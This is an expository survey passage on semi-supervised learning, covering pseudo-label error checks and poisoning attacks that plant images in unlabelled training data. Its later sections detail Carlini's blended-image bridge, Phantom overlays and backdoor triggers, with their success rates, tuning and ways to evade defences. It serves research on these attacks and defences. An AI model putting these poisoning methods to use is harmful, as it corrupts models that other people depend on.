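Many datasets have no natural second view, so some methods use a second network instead. In Cross Labeling Supervision, the method of Yao and colleagues, two networks of the same design start from different random parameters and train on the same images. Each learns from its own pseudo-labels and from the other's confident ones. With H as the entropy of a prediction and K classes, a label has the weight

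w = 1 − H / ln K

and it passes to the other network only if w exceeds 0.85. With ten classes, this takes a confidence of roughly 0.89 to 0.94, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. The exchange is therefore a confidence test, and the two networks don't have to agree. Each network also gives every image a complementary label, which is a negative label for the class it considers least likely.

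Yao and colleagues measured these additions to FixMatch separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | With weights and complementary labels | With the exchange as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 88.29 | 90.24 | 91.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 94.85 | 94.98 | 95.55 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 51.81 | 53.42 | 55.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 77.33 | 78.31 | 79.27 |

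With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the exchange added about 1.6 points, less than the spread between runs. It also helped in every other setting tested, and the gains on CIFAR-100 with 400 and 10,000 labels were larger than the spread, so the benefit is probably real but small. Relying too heavily on the other network raised the error again, which the paper attributes to that network's inaccurate labels.

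Yao and colleagues show that the two networks' parameters stay far apart during training, even as their pseudo-labels become more alike, and take this as evidence that the networks remain different. But distance between parameters is weak evidence that the networks make independent errors, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters without changing any of its predictions. Both networks also learn from the same images and seed labels, so if one mislabels an image, the other is likely to do so too. A direct test would count the images that both get wrong, which requires true labels. Chen and colleagues' 2025 method for hyperspectral images adds a second output layer to one network. This probably separates the errors even less, because the two output layers share all the earlier layers.

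### Averaged teachers

After each training step in Mean Teacher, the teacher's parameters θₜ move slightly towards the student's parameters θₛ:

θₜ ← m · θₜ + (1 − m) · θₛ

where m is a number just below 1. The student then trains to match the teacher's predictions. Averaging smooths out brief fluctuations in the student, which makes the targets steadier.

Yao and colleagues object that the teacher is too closely tied to the student. If an error lasts long enough to enter the average, the student has to match a teacher that repeats it, which they argue can make the misclassification irreversible. They did not test this claim directly, but they showed that an averaged network stays close to the original.

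A simple linear model supports part of the objection. Suppose m is 0.999 and the student's margin for a wrong class jumps from −1 to +1. After t steps the teacher's margin is 1 − 2 · 0.999ᵗ, which turns positive after about 693 steps. If the student recovers sooner, the teacher never gives the wrong label. But once the teacher's margin has reached about +1, the student's margin must return to −1 and stay there for about 693 steps before the teacher's label changes back. Meanwhile, the teacher's targets train the student towards the mistake. Averaging therefore delays errors and corrections equally. The mistake becomes permanent only if nothing else, such as a similar labelled image, keeps the student on the right answer for long enough.

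In Yao and colleagues' comparison, Mean Teacher was more accurate than the Π-model, with 69.44% against 46.24% for 250 labels and 91.22% against 86.41% for 4,000. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) lists only 84.13% for Mean Teacher with 4,000 labels and the same network design.

A system can also compare a new prediction with its own earlier predictions for the same input. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this while a deployed model adapts to a stream of new images. They keep a running average of the predicted probabilities for each image, and if the latest prediction departs too far from that average, they leave the image out when estimating the statistics of its class. A new image has no earlier predictions and can pass automatically, so they also apply a confidence threshold.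 The comparison can catch a sudden change in prediction, but not an error the model has made from the beginning.

### Semantic drift and rules of exclusion

Before deep networks became common, researchers saw the same feedback in systems that learn lists of words from the web. Such a system might start with a few city names, find phrases that often surround them, such as "mayor of", and use those phrases to find more cities, which supply more phrases. Over many rounds, labelling errors accumulate and the category moves away from its intended meaning, a failure called semantic drift.

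Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, tried to limit drift by having a system learn many categories together. People specified which categories exclude each other. Once the system accepts "Boston" as a city and "mayor of" as a phrase that indicates a city, it uses both as negative examples for "scientist". It considers a new word for a category only if the word appears with at least two accepted phrases, and at least three times as often with accepted phrases as with negative ones. For relations, it also checks that each name belongs to the right category. For example, it accepts a pair of names for "is chief executive of" only if it has classified one as a person and the other as a company.

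They ran the system for 15 rounds on about 514 million sentences from the web, starting each category with 10 to 20 examples and five phrases. A judge checked 30 accepted items from each category and relation without knowing which version had produced them. The table gives the average percentage that were correct:

| Version | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 92 | 83 | 84 |
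| No sharing of newly accepted items as evidence | 86 | 76 | 64 |
| No type checks on relations | 74 | 68 | 62 |

The gap in precision between the full system and the one without sharing grew from 6 points to 20. For sports, precision after 15 rounds was 97% with the constraints and 27% without them. The constraints also removed few correct answers. On average, the full system accepted 970 items per category with a precision of 83%, so about 805 were right and 165 wrong. Without sharing, it accepted 1,337 with a precision of 63%, or about 842 right and 495 wrong.

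Exclusion did not help with hobbies, where precision fell from 67% to 20% even with all the constraints. After the system accepted the phrase "the types of", the category drifted into a general list of plural nouns. The countries category also took in regions such as the "Baltic Republics". Most of these wrong entries presumably belonged to no other category the system was learning, so nothing marked them as negative examples. Carlson and colleagues expect adding more categories to help.

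These rules bring in only limited human knowledge. A person decides that no city is a scientist, but the system decides which words are cities. If it wrongly accepts a scientist's name as a city, the rule then counts against correctly labelling that name as a scientist.

### Correcting the teacher with true labels

Meta Pseudo Labels, the method of Pham and colleagues, judges pseudo-labels by their effect on a student. It repeats these steps:

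1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images.
2. The student takes one training step on those labels.
3. The student predicts the classes of a batch of truly labelled images.
4. If the step improved these predictions, the teacher becomes more likely to give such labels again, and if it made them worse, less likely.

Formally, let Lᵤ be the student's loss against the teacher's labels and Lₗ its loss on true labels. With a step size η, the student moves from θₛ to

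θₛ′ = θₛ − η · ∇Lᵤ(θₜ, θₛ)

and the teacher adjusts θₜ to lower Lₗ(θₛ′). Ideally the teacher would look at the fully trained student, but that would mean differentiating through its whole training run, so Pham and colleagues use a single step.

The linear model from the discussion of neighbours shows when this works. Suppose the teacher labels a photograph of a dog "cat", and the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. A labelled photograph of another dog has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the student gives it a 0.45 probability of being a cat. One training step on the false label raises that probability to 0.54, which raises the loss on the true label from 0.60 to 0.78 and gives the teacher a signal against the false label. If the similarity were zero, the loss on the labelled photograph would stay the same and the teacher would get no such signal.

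During this phase the student trains only on the teacher's labels, so its predictions for the images with true labels are more informative than those of a model that has already fitted those labels. The student's predictions are still not fully independent of the true labels, because the teacher also trains on them and can pass what it learns to the student.

Pham and colleagues first tried Meta Pseudo Labels on two interlocking crescents of 1,000 points each, with only six labelled points. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and ended with half the data misclassified, including some of the labelled points, while Meta Pseudo Labels separated the crescents correctly. Over repeated trials, Meta Pseudo Labels succeeded much more often than ordinary pseudo-labelling, though the paper gives no success rate.

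On ImageNet with about 10% of the labels (128,000), Meta Pseudo Labels reached 73.89% accuracy in a single run, compared with 68.07% for UDA and 76.89% for training with every label. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it reached 96.11%, compared with 94.53% for UDA. The feedback may not account for the whole gain, because the teacher in these tests also trained with UDA's loss and the student had a final round of training on the true labels. The ImageNet test also had far more outside evidence than a system with 40 seed labels would have.

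Sun and colleagues' 2025 regression method and *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) also rely on correctly labelled examples to limit the effect of wrong labels.

### Errors that only outside evidence can reveal

Checks that use only model outputs cannot catch every error. Imagine two collections with the same photographs and the same seed labels, where no labelled photograph shows an animal in snow. The animals in snow are foxes in one collection and cats in the other. The same training run would give the same predictions for both, with the same confidence and the same agreement between altered copies. An averaged teacher or a second network would also behave identically on both. Any check based on these outputs must therefore accept the label "fox" in both collections or reject it in both, although the label is right in only one.

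Telling the two cases apart requires information that differs between them. One correctly labelled cat in snow would be enough, and a caption written by someone who saw the animal might be. Co-training can therefore find errors that a second network cannot, provided its second view carries separate information about the class.

Statistics from labelled data are a weaker form of outside evidence. While a deployed model adapts, Su and colleagues compare the network's internal representations of new inputs with stored averages and spreads for each class, which they calculate from the original labelled data. For each class k, let Sₖ be the bell curve that fits the original data and Tₖ the one that fits the new inputs with that pseudo-label. Training then lowers

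Σₖ KL(Sₖ ‖ Tₖ)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two curves match and grows as they separate. They found that self-training without this anchor did not reliably beat other methods, and its accuracy could decline after the model had processed enough new inputs. With the anchor, their method had error rates about 4 and 5 percentage points lower than an earlier method, TTT++, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. TTT++ also uses stored statistics, though not class by class, so these gains do not measure the value of having an anchor at all.

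This kind of anchor can detect a whole class moving away from its original position, but it can miss a few wrong labels because they hardly affect the class average. If 1% of the inputs in a class are mislabelled and lie four standard deviations from its centre, they move the average by only 0.04 standard deviations.

An attacker can look for inputs that fool all the checkers at once. Suppose he can test inputs only on A. If A and B make independent errors, one in ten of the inputs that fool A will also fool B, so he needs about ten times as many candidates as he would to fool A alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, he needs only about 1.2 times as many. With copies of both models, he can search directly for inputs that fool both. Consistency training may also help him by spreading a wrong label from one input to another.

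Separate sources of information give less protection if the attacker controls all of them. Co-training on web pages benefits because the person who writes a page usually doesn't write the links to it, but an attacker can publish both the page and the pages that link to it. Even without access to the true labels, an attacker can choose inputs that resemble none of the labelled examples, which is where the feedback in Meta Pseudo Labels is weakest.

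## Planted unlabelled examples that change one chosen prediction

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can make a model misclassify one chosen photograph, but work normally on everything else, just by planting images in its unlabelled training data. In seven of eight attempts on CIFAR-10, about 50 planted images in a pool of 50,000 made FixMatch give the chosen photograph the attacker's label.

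### What the attacker controls

Carlini assumes that the victim has a few labelled images and collects many unlabelled ones from the public internet without checking them. The attacker can upload images there, but his images must make up less than 1% of the unlabelled pool. He cannot label them, alter the victim's labels or interfere with training.

The attacker chooses a target image x* and a wrong class y*, and the attack succeeds if the trained model assigns x* to y*. In the basic version, the attacker also knows the type of network, the training method and at least one seed image of class y*. Carlini suggests that the attacker could get a seed image from a data leak, or from attacks that recover training data from a trained model. The planted images did not reduce accuracy on other images in Carlini's experiments, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

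### A toy case on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. The seed for the wrong class is at 0, the seed for the true class is at 1.6, and the target is at 1.0. In each round, every unlabelled point within 0.3 of a labelled point takes that point's label and keeps it.

Without an attack, no label reaches the target, because the nearest seed is 0.6 away. If the finished classifier gives such leftover points the label of the nearest labelled point, it gets the target right. Now the attacker plants points at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75:

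| Round | Point that takes the wrong label | Distance from the last labelled point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 (the target) | 0.25 |

Without the middle point, the wrong label spreads only as far as 0.25, because the next planted point is 0.5 away. The target is still closer to the true-class seed than to any point with the wrong label, so the attack fails. Any gap wider than 0.3 has the same effect.

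Genuine data can also block the attack. If an ordinary unlabelled point lies at 1.3, it receives the true label in round one and passes it to the target in round two, before the wrong label arrives. A target with few correctly labelled neighbours should therefore be easier to attack. Under the toy rule, the target keeps the first label it receives. FixMatch recomputes its labels, so in a real network both the genuine and the planted points keep affecting the target throughout training.

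### A bridge of blended images

For images, Carlini builds the chain by blending a correctly labelled seed image x′ of class y* with the target, pixel by pixel:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

At α = 0 the blend is the seed image, and at α = 1 it is the target. If a pixel's brightness is 200 in the seed image and 100 in the target, it is 175 at α = 0.25. The attacker plants many such blends, including an unlabelled copy of the target. Carlini adapted the idea from attacks on clustering algorithms, in which planted points bridge two separate groups and make the algorithm merge them. A chain of intermediate faces could work the same way against a face recognition system that updates itself.

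The label spreads along the bridge in the same way that an accidental error spreads between similar images. Training on the seed image with its human label also raises the network's confidence in y* for the nearest blends. Each blend that passes the threshold then raises the confidence in y* for the next one, until the label reaches the target.

Carlini recorded the predictions during one FixMatch run. At first the network gave every planted image a probability of about 10% for y*, which is chance level with ten classes. After ten passes over the data it began to classify the seed image correctly, and the blend at α = 0.25 followed. The target changed class at pass 80. In terms of the earlier theory, the bridge breaks separation because it connects images from different classes as neighbours.

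The spacing of the blends matters, as the toy case suggests. Carlini drew the values of α at random from a density function and compared eleven such functions, using FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The table shows five of them, with successes out of eight attempts:

| Density at α | 0.1% planted | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − α)² | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| α | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Uniform | 4 | 6 | 8 |
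| 1 − α | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 − α | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The best function, 1.5 − α, places images three times as densely near the seed image as near the target. Of 50 images, about 31 fall in the first half of the bridge and 19 in the second. The function (1 − α)² places only one image in a thousand beyond α = 0.9, and the wrong label typically spread about that far and stopped. The function α places only 6% of the images below α = 0.25. With it, the label usually stopped spreading near the start, but whenever it got past 0.25 it reached the target.

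For a fixed number of planted images, one bridge worked better than several bridges from different seed images. Carlini also tried to calculate the best spacing but failed because each blend's effect depends on which others are present. The same is true in the toy case, where the point at 0.75 is essential if the point at 0.5 is present and useless otherwise.

### Success rates

Carlini tested the attack on FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, a method that averages the predictions for several altered copies of an image and sharpens the result into a soft label. CIFAR-10 and SVHN had 40 seed labels each, and STL-10 had 1,000. The table again gives successes out of eight:

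| Dataset and method | 0.1% planted | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10, MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The attack succeeded in 43 of 64 trials (67%) when planted examples made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 58 of 64 (91%) when they made up 0.5%. According to Carlini, attacks that insert correctly labelled images into an ordinary labelled dataset need to add about 1% of the data for the same effect.

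The individual entries are much less certain than the averages. Seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. The figure for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 probably also slightly overstates the attack's success, because Carlini chose the best of eleven density functions on that task. But FixMatch resisted the attack no better on SVHN, where he had not tuned the attack. He kept the number of attempts low because a single FixMatch run takes 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

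The share of planted images may matter more than their number. At a share of 0.1%, the attack succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts on CIFAR-10, with about 50 planted images, and in 16 of 24 on SVHN, with about 600. With only 250 images on CIFAR-10, a share of 0.5%, it succeeded in all 24 attempts. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets differ in other ways, but if the share does matter more, the attack may be less practical on very large collections. According to *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired internet domains that it indexes. That is about 40,000 images, but only a tenth of the smallest share that Carlini tested. The same attacker might supply a larger share of the images if the victim collected a smaller set for a narrower task.

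To see whether some images are easier to attack than others, Carlini trained another 1,600 FixMatch models, one for each pairing of 40 seed images with 40 targets. To save time he used half the unlabelled images and a quarter of the training, and the success rate fell to 51%. Attacks with "bird" or "cat" as the wrong label succeeded 85% of the time, but those with "horse" only 25%. Each class had only four seed images, so the gap may reflect those images rather than the classes. Some seed images worked against almost any target, and some targets almost always kept their true label. Carlini found no explanation. Part of the reason might be that some targets have more correctly labelled neighbours than others, but he did not measure this.

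### More seed labels

More seed labels protected some methods but not FixMatch. With 0.1% planted, the successes were as follows:

| Seed labels | FixMatch, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | UDA and MixMatch, CIFAR-10 | UDA and MixMatch, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| 250 | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 4,000 | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

Extra labels should help when one of them falls near the target, like the point at 1.3 in the toy case. Even with 4,000 labels, most of FixMatch's targets were evidently still vulnerable. But the counts are noisy. For MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% of the unlabelled examples planted, Carlini reports four successes out of eight in the first set of experiments and six out of eight in this one.

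### Attacks with different knowledge

An attacker who knows no seed image has to start the bridge from an unlabelled image of class y*. When Carlini tried this without any other change, the two end images always finished with the same label as each other, but it was rarely y*. Most often it was a third class that neither image belonged to, because a blend along the bridge had crossed the confidence threshold for that class by chance and its label had spread in both directions.

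Carlini then added more bridges from the starting image to several other images, which made the network more likely to label the starting image correctly. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 17 of 48 attacks now succeeded with 0.5% of the unlabelled data planted, and 24 of 48 with 1%. With a known seed image, 43 of 48 had succeeded at 0.5%. Every attack without a seed image still made the model misclassify the target, which is enough for an attacker who only wants the model not to recognise it.

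A person who looks at the pool might notice that the blends look like double exposures. Carlini therefore built another bridge with a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic images from lists of numbers. Gradually changing the list gradually changes the image, for example by turning a face from left to right. The network can only approximate a given image, so short pixel blends still connect the generated images to the real ones at both ends. When planted images made up 1% of the pool, attacks using this bridge succeeded in nine of ten attempts on CIFAR-10.

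A third variant exploits models that continue training from known parameters. The attacker can search for a slightly altered copy of the target that the starting model already assigns to y*, and begin the bridge there. The copy is close to the target, so the label has only a short distance to spread. Carlini planted 0.1% of the data and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. He calls this more effective than the basic attack, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish the result from seven of eight.

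### Are more accurate methods more vulnerable?

Carlini argues that more accurate methods are more vulnerable, and that progress in semi-supervised learning will therefore make the problem worse. He compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, using 250 labels and planting 0.2% of the unlabelled examples, and averaged each result over ten trained models. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely succeeded on the four older methods, which included Lee's pseudo-labelling and Mean Teacher and reached only about 60% accuracy.

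The older methods differ from the recent ones in many ways besides accuracy. Carlini therefore lowered the accuracy of the three recent methods to between 70% and 80%, by training slightly smaller networks for fewer steps, and found that the attack's success was clearly related to accuracy. But shorter training also gives the label less time to spread to the target. In the recorded run, the target changed class only at pass 80, and in the toy case, stopping after three rounds would have prevented the change. The reduced training may therefore have lowered both accuracy and vulnerability without one causing the other.

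On SVHN, Carlini's attack succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts against FixMatch and 15 of 24 against MixMatch. If the two methods were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly one comparison in five. His tests with different shares of planted examples gave counts of 22 and 14, which are stronger evidence of a difference. However, he reused the same images across settings, so the 24 attempts are not independent.

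Carlini acknowledges that he worked mainly with recent methods and may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit them, though he thinks its simplicity makes this unlikely. This could have happened with the density function, which he selected using FixMatch. He also limits the claim to comparisons between methods, because giving a single method more seed labels makes it more accurate but often less vulnerable, since it relies less on guessed labels.

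His proposed explanation is that better methods extract more from the unlabelled data. This fits the mechanism, because a method that hardly passes labels from one image to the next would resist the bridge but would also gain little from unlabelled images. Accuracy itself need not cause the weakness, since a future method could be more accurate while relying less on chains of similar images.

### Finding the planted images

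According to Carlini, general defences against poisoning are poorly suited to this attack. Training the finished model further on clean data requires a large clean labelled set, which a victim who needs semi-supervised learning seldom has. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, but its protection weakens exponentially as planted examples are added, so it works against at most three to five of them.

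The simple blends are easy to find because any three of them lie on a straight line in pixel space, which real photographs almost never do. Carlini found them in under ten minutes on one GPU by testing samples from the pool. This test doesn't work on the bridge made with the generative network.

A broader test uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. The planted images are so similar that they all end up in the largest group, and deleting that group stopped the attack. But the test depends on how the defender measures distance. Carlini used pixel differences, and he expects that an attacker could evade the test by shifting the planted images slightly or changing their colours.

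### The training-record test

Carlini's main defence examines how predictions change during training instead of how images look. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on many neighbours, but a planted image depends mostly on the planted image before it, so its prediction should change in the same way slightly later.

The defender saves the model's predictions for every unlabelled image after each pass over the data. Write pᵢ(u) for the class probabilities of image u after pass i, and let

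dᵢ(u) = pᵢ₊₁(u) − pᵢ(u)

be the change from one pass to the next. The record of u from pass a to pass b consists of these changes and the last prediction:

μ(u; a, b) = [dₐ(u), …, d_{b−1}(u), p_b(u)]

With K passes numbered from 0 to K − 1, the influence of u on v is

Influence(u, v) = ‖μ(u; 0, K−2) − μ(v; 1, K−1)‖²

which is the sum of squared differences between the record of u and the record of v one pass later. Despite the name, a low value indicates strong influence.

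Suppose that over four passes, the model gives a planted image u probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90 for the attacker's class, and gives the next planted image v probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The first record of u and the later record of v are both [0.40, 0.40, 0.90], so the influence value for u and v is 0. An ordinary image w with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 has the later record [0.10, 0.40, 0.80], so the value for u and w is 0.30² + 0² + 0.10² = 0.10.

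For each image, the test averages this measure over its five closest neighbours. Using two to ten neighbours gave similar results. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% planted, ordinary images averaged about 0.02, while planted images averaged 0.00003 and were all below 0.0002. The two groups were also completely separate in further runs of FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

When the attack failed, the test still detected every planted image, but it also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones, about 50 images on CIFAR-10. Removing them did not measurably reduce accuracy. The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were mostly near-duplicates, which affect one another's predictions, and removing one of several copies does a model little harm.

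Removing the flagged images requires a second training run. The first run produces the record, and the second trains a new model without those images. A victim could also have people review the flagged images before deleting any. This would take far less work than reviewing the whole pool, but people may not recognise a well-made planted image. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack on active learning, in which a model selects unlabelled images for people to label. The attack plants a trigger even though the human labels are correct.

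Carlini warns that future attacks will probably defeat the training-record test. He evaluated it against bridges that were not designed to evade it. An attacker could try placing some planted images close to genuine photographs, so that their predictions depend on more neighbours. This might also let the true label spread onto the bridge, but Carlini did not test the idea. Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, criticises poisoning defences more broadly, arguing that most are supported only by experiments and that an attacker who adapts to them can easily evade them. He proposes certified defences, which, unlike Carlini's test, come with a proof of how much poisoning they withstand.

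### Other attacks and later defences

An attacker can also use unlabelled data to reduce a model's overall accuracy. In *Phantom*, Knauer, Rieger and colleagues (2024) overlaid ordinary photographs with faint parts of images they guessed were among the seeds. For example, a photograph of a snake might contain a cat and a tiger at 10% strength. Early in training, a network that has nearly memorised its few seed images recognises the faint cat and labels the whole picture "cat". It then trains on a picture that mostly shows a snake but is labelled "cat".

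With overlays on 5% of the pool, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.64% to 68.71% for UDA and from 89.10% to 83.68% for FixMatch. The attack needs only a few correct guesses about the seed images. UDA's accuracy still fell to 73.71% when one guess in ten was right and the right guesses covered a tenth of the seeds. Such guesses would be easier if the seed images came from well-known public datasets, which would also make Carlini's assumption of one known seed image more plausible.

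Knauer and colleagues tried Carlini's bridge for the same purpose. With 10% of the pool planted, UDA reached 81.03% accuracy, slightly more than without an attack. This agrees with Carlini's finding that the bridge leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A victim who watches for a drop in accuracy could therefore notice *Phantom* but would miss the bridge.

They also uploaded their images to private areas of Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest and downloaded them again, and the attack still worked after the platforms' processing. Blends might also survive this processing, but the experiment did not include them. A network trained to spot the overlays caught only 44.52% of them at 10% strength. The main tests did not include Carlini's training record, which might fail to detect these images because each one depends on seed images rather than a chain of other planted images.

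Attempts to turn the bridge into a backdoor that a trigger activates on any input have had mixed results. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) adds a trigger to every planted image and uses blends to influence the images' pseudo-labels. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022), by contrast, reports that a backdoor based on Carlini's blends did not reach high success rates.

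Similar weaknesses appear outside ordinary semi-supervised learning. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) extends the attack to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Carlini predicted that self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels at first, would also be vulnerable. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) supports this prediction by poisoning an image network's unlabelled training data. Classifiers later built on that network assign unaltered inputs chosen by the attacker to classes the attacker also chose, and one attack can affect several classifiers. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) plants a trigger in a system that groups images without labels.

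Several recent defences, including those in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* and *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2025), aim to remove or weaken a trigger that recurs across planted images. Lee and colleagues report that their method cuts the success rate of such attacks from 99.78% to 0%. A bridge has no recurring trigger, so these results are little evidence of how well the defences would work against one. Blurring, a step in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, turns a blend of two images into the same blend of the two blurred images, so the bridge's chain of images stays intact.

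The defence in *SAGE* starts from a set of verified examples and uses similarity to clean the rest of the data. The study considers three attacks on labelled datasets, all of which plant only correctly labelled images. Similarity to verified examples could be misleading against a bridge, because the first planted images closely resemble a correctly labelled seed.

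## Hidden triggers planted through unlabelled data

A backdoor changes the prediction for any input that carries the trigger, including photographs taken after training, whereas Carlini's bridge changes it for one photograph that the attacker chose beforehand. To plant a backdoor in labelled data, an attacker can add a small white square to pictures of cats, cars and ships and label them all "horse". The square is the only thing these pictures share, so the network learns to associate it with "horse". In unlabelled data the attacker can still add the square, but the victim's model supplies the labels. It will mostly label the cats "cat" and the cars "car", so the square appears with every label and doesn't help the network predict any of them.

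### Two ways to obtain the label

The simpler solution is to add the trigger to pictures of horses. The model labels them "horse" because they show horses, trains on that label, and gradually associates the trigger with the label too. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat, and the model labels it "horse". Every pseudo-label in such an attack can be correct, so a defence that checks for corrupted targets may find none.

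The other solution is to alter images so that the model assigns them to the target class. The attacker can add faint noise calculated to mislead a classifier, or blend a picture of another class with one of a horse.

Attacks on labelled data similarly divide into dirty-label attacks, which change the labels, and clean-label attacks, which change only the images. According to *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), early work found that a fixed trigger on ordinary target-class images had little effect. Making those images harder to classify solved this by forcing the network to rely on the trigger.

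### What a trigger must survive

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr first tried existing attacks on five semi-supervised methods. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2% of the training data, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they contain the trigger.

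The DeHiB attack adds misleading noise to images of several classes, then adds a trigger. It succeeded 11–36% of the time when the attacker had the victim's labelled images, and about 1% of the time with only similar images. Cropping and other alterations disrupted the noise, so the model gave the images a mixture of labels. A second attack put small squares on target-class images. The model labelled these images correctly, but cropping often removed the squares, and the attack succeeded at most about 10% of the time. Narcissus, which uses a calculated noise pattern as its trigger, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

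In a further test, Shejwalkar and colleagues supplied true labels but kept the strong alterations. Narcissus then succeeded 99.5% of the time and the small squares 0%. The squares evidently failed because the alterations destroyed them. Narcissus probably failed on unlabelled data mainly because its images no longer received the target label.

Their own trigger is a faint grid that covers the whole image and repeats, so that any crop still contains part of it. They added it to target-class images, usually poisoning 0.2% of the data. The table gives the success rates in per cent, including those for ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch with stronger alterations:

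| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | not tested |

At one point Shejwalkar and colleagues claim more than 80% in every case, but four of the 18 results are between 49.8% and 57.1%. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

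The attacker is described as weak, knowing which training method the victim uses but not the network or the training images. However, the brightness of the grid varied between methods and datasets, from 10 to 40 on a scale of 255, and an attacker who had to guess the right brightness might do worse.

More seed labels did not reliably reduce the attack's success rate, which stayed above 90% against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 in almost every test with 50 to 500 labels. In Carlini's attack, a seed label near the target can block the bridge of poisoned examples, but in this attack extra labels can help the model recognise the poisoned horse images and give them the label the attacker wants.

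Adding more poisoned images did not always help the attacker. In shorter training runs, the attack worked best when poisoned images made up 0.2–0.4% of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that when there are too many, some receive labels other than the target, and the network then learns to ignore the trigger. The attack was also weaker when the target was "bird" or "cat", classes that the model recognised less accurately.

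### Why moderate alterations work best

Connor and Emanuele studied how the strength of an alteration affects the pseudo-labels. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and poisoned 500 images of the target class, 1% of the training set. Each poisoned image had a pattern in all four corners, and most also had noise designed to make a classifier mislabel the image.

With the trigger alone, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, although it worked poorly for some target classes. Adding noise of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel raised the average to 93.6%, but with noise of up to 32 levels the attack failed. When the same images had fixed true labels, the success rate was 32.9% without noise and 82.6% with up to 8 levels, and it kept rising with more noise.

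The linear model from the earlier sections helps explain the difference. Take the triggered images that pass the confidence threshold. Let a be the share with the pseudo-label "horse", and p the average probability that the model gives "horse" on the strongly altered copies. The average training step on the trigger's weight is then proportional to

a − p

so the trigger gains weight only if "horse" is the label more often than the model already predicts. Three invented cases show the effect:

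| Noise | a | p | a − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Without noise, the model already recognises the horses and has little to learn from the trigger. Moderate noise hides the horse but usually leaves the label unchanged. Strong noise changes the labels as well. If the labels were fixed at their true values, a would stay at 1.00 and stronger noise would keep helping the attacker.

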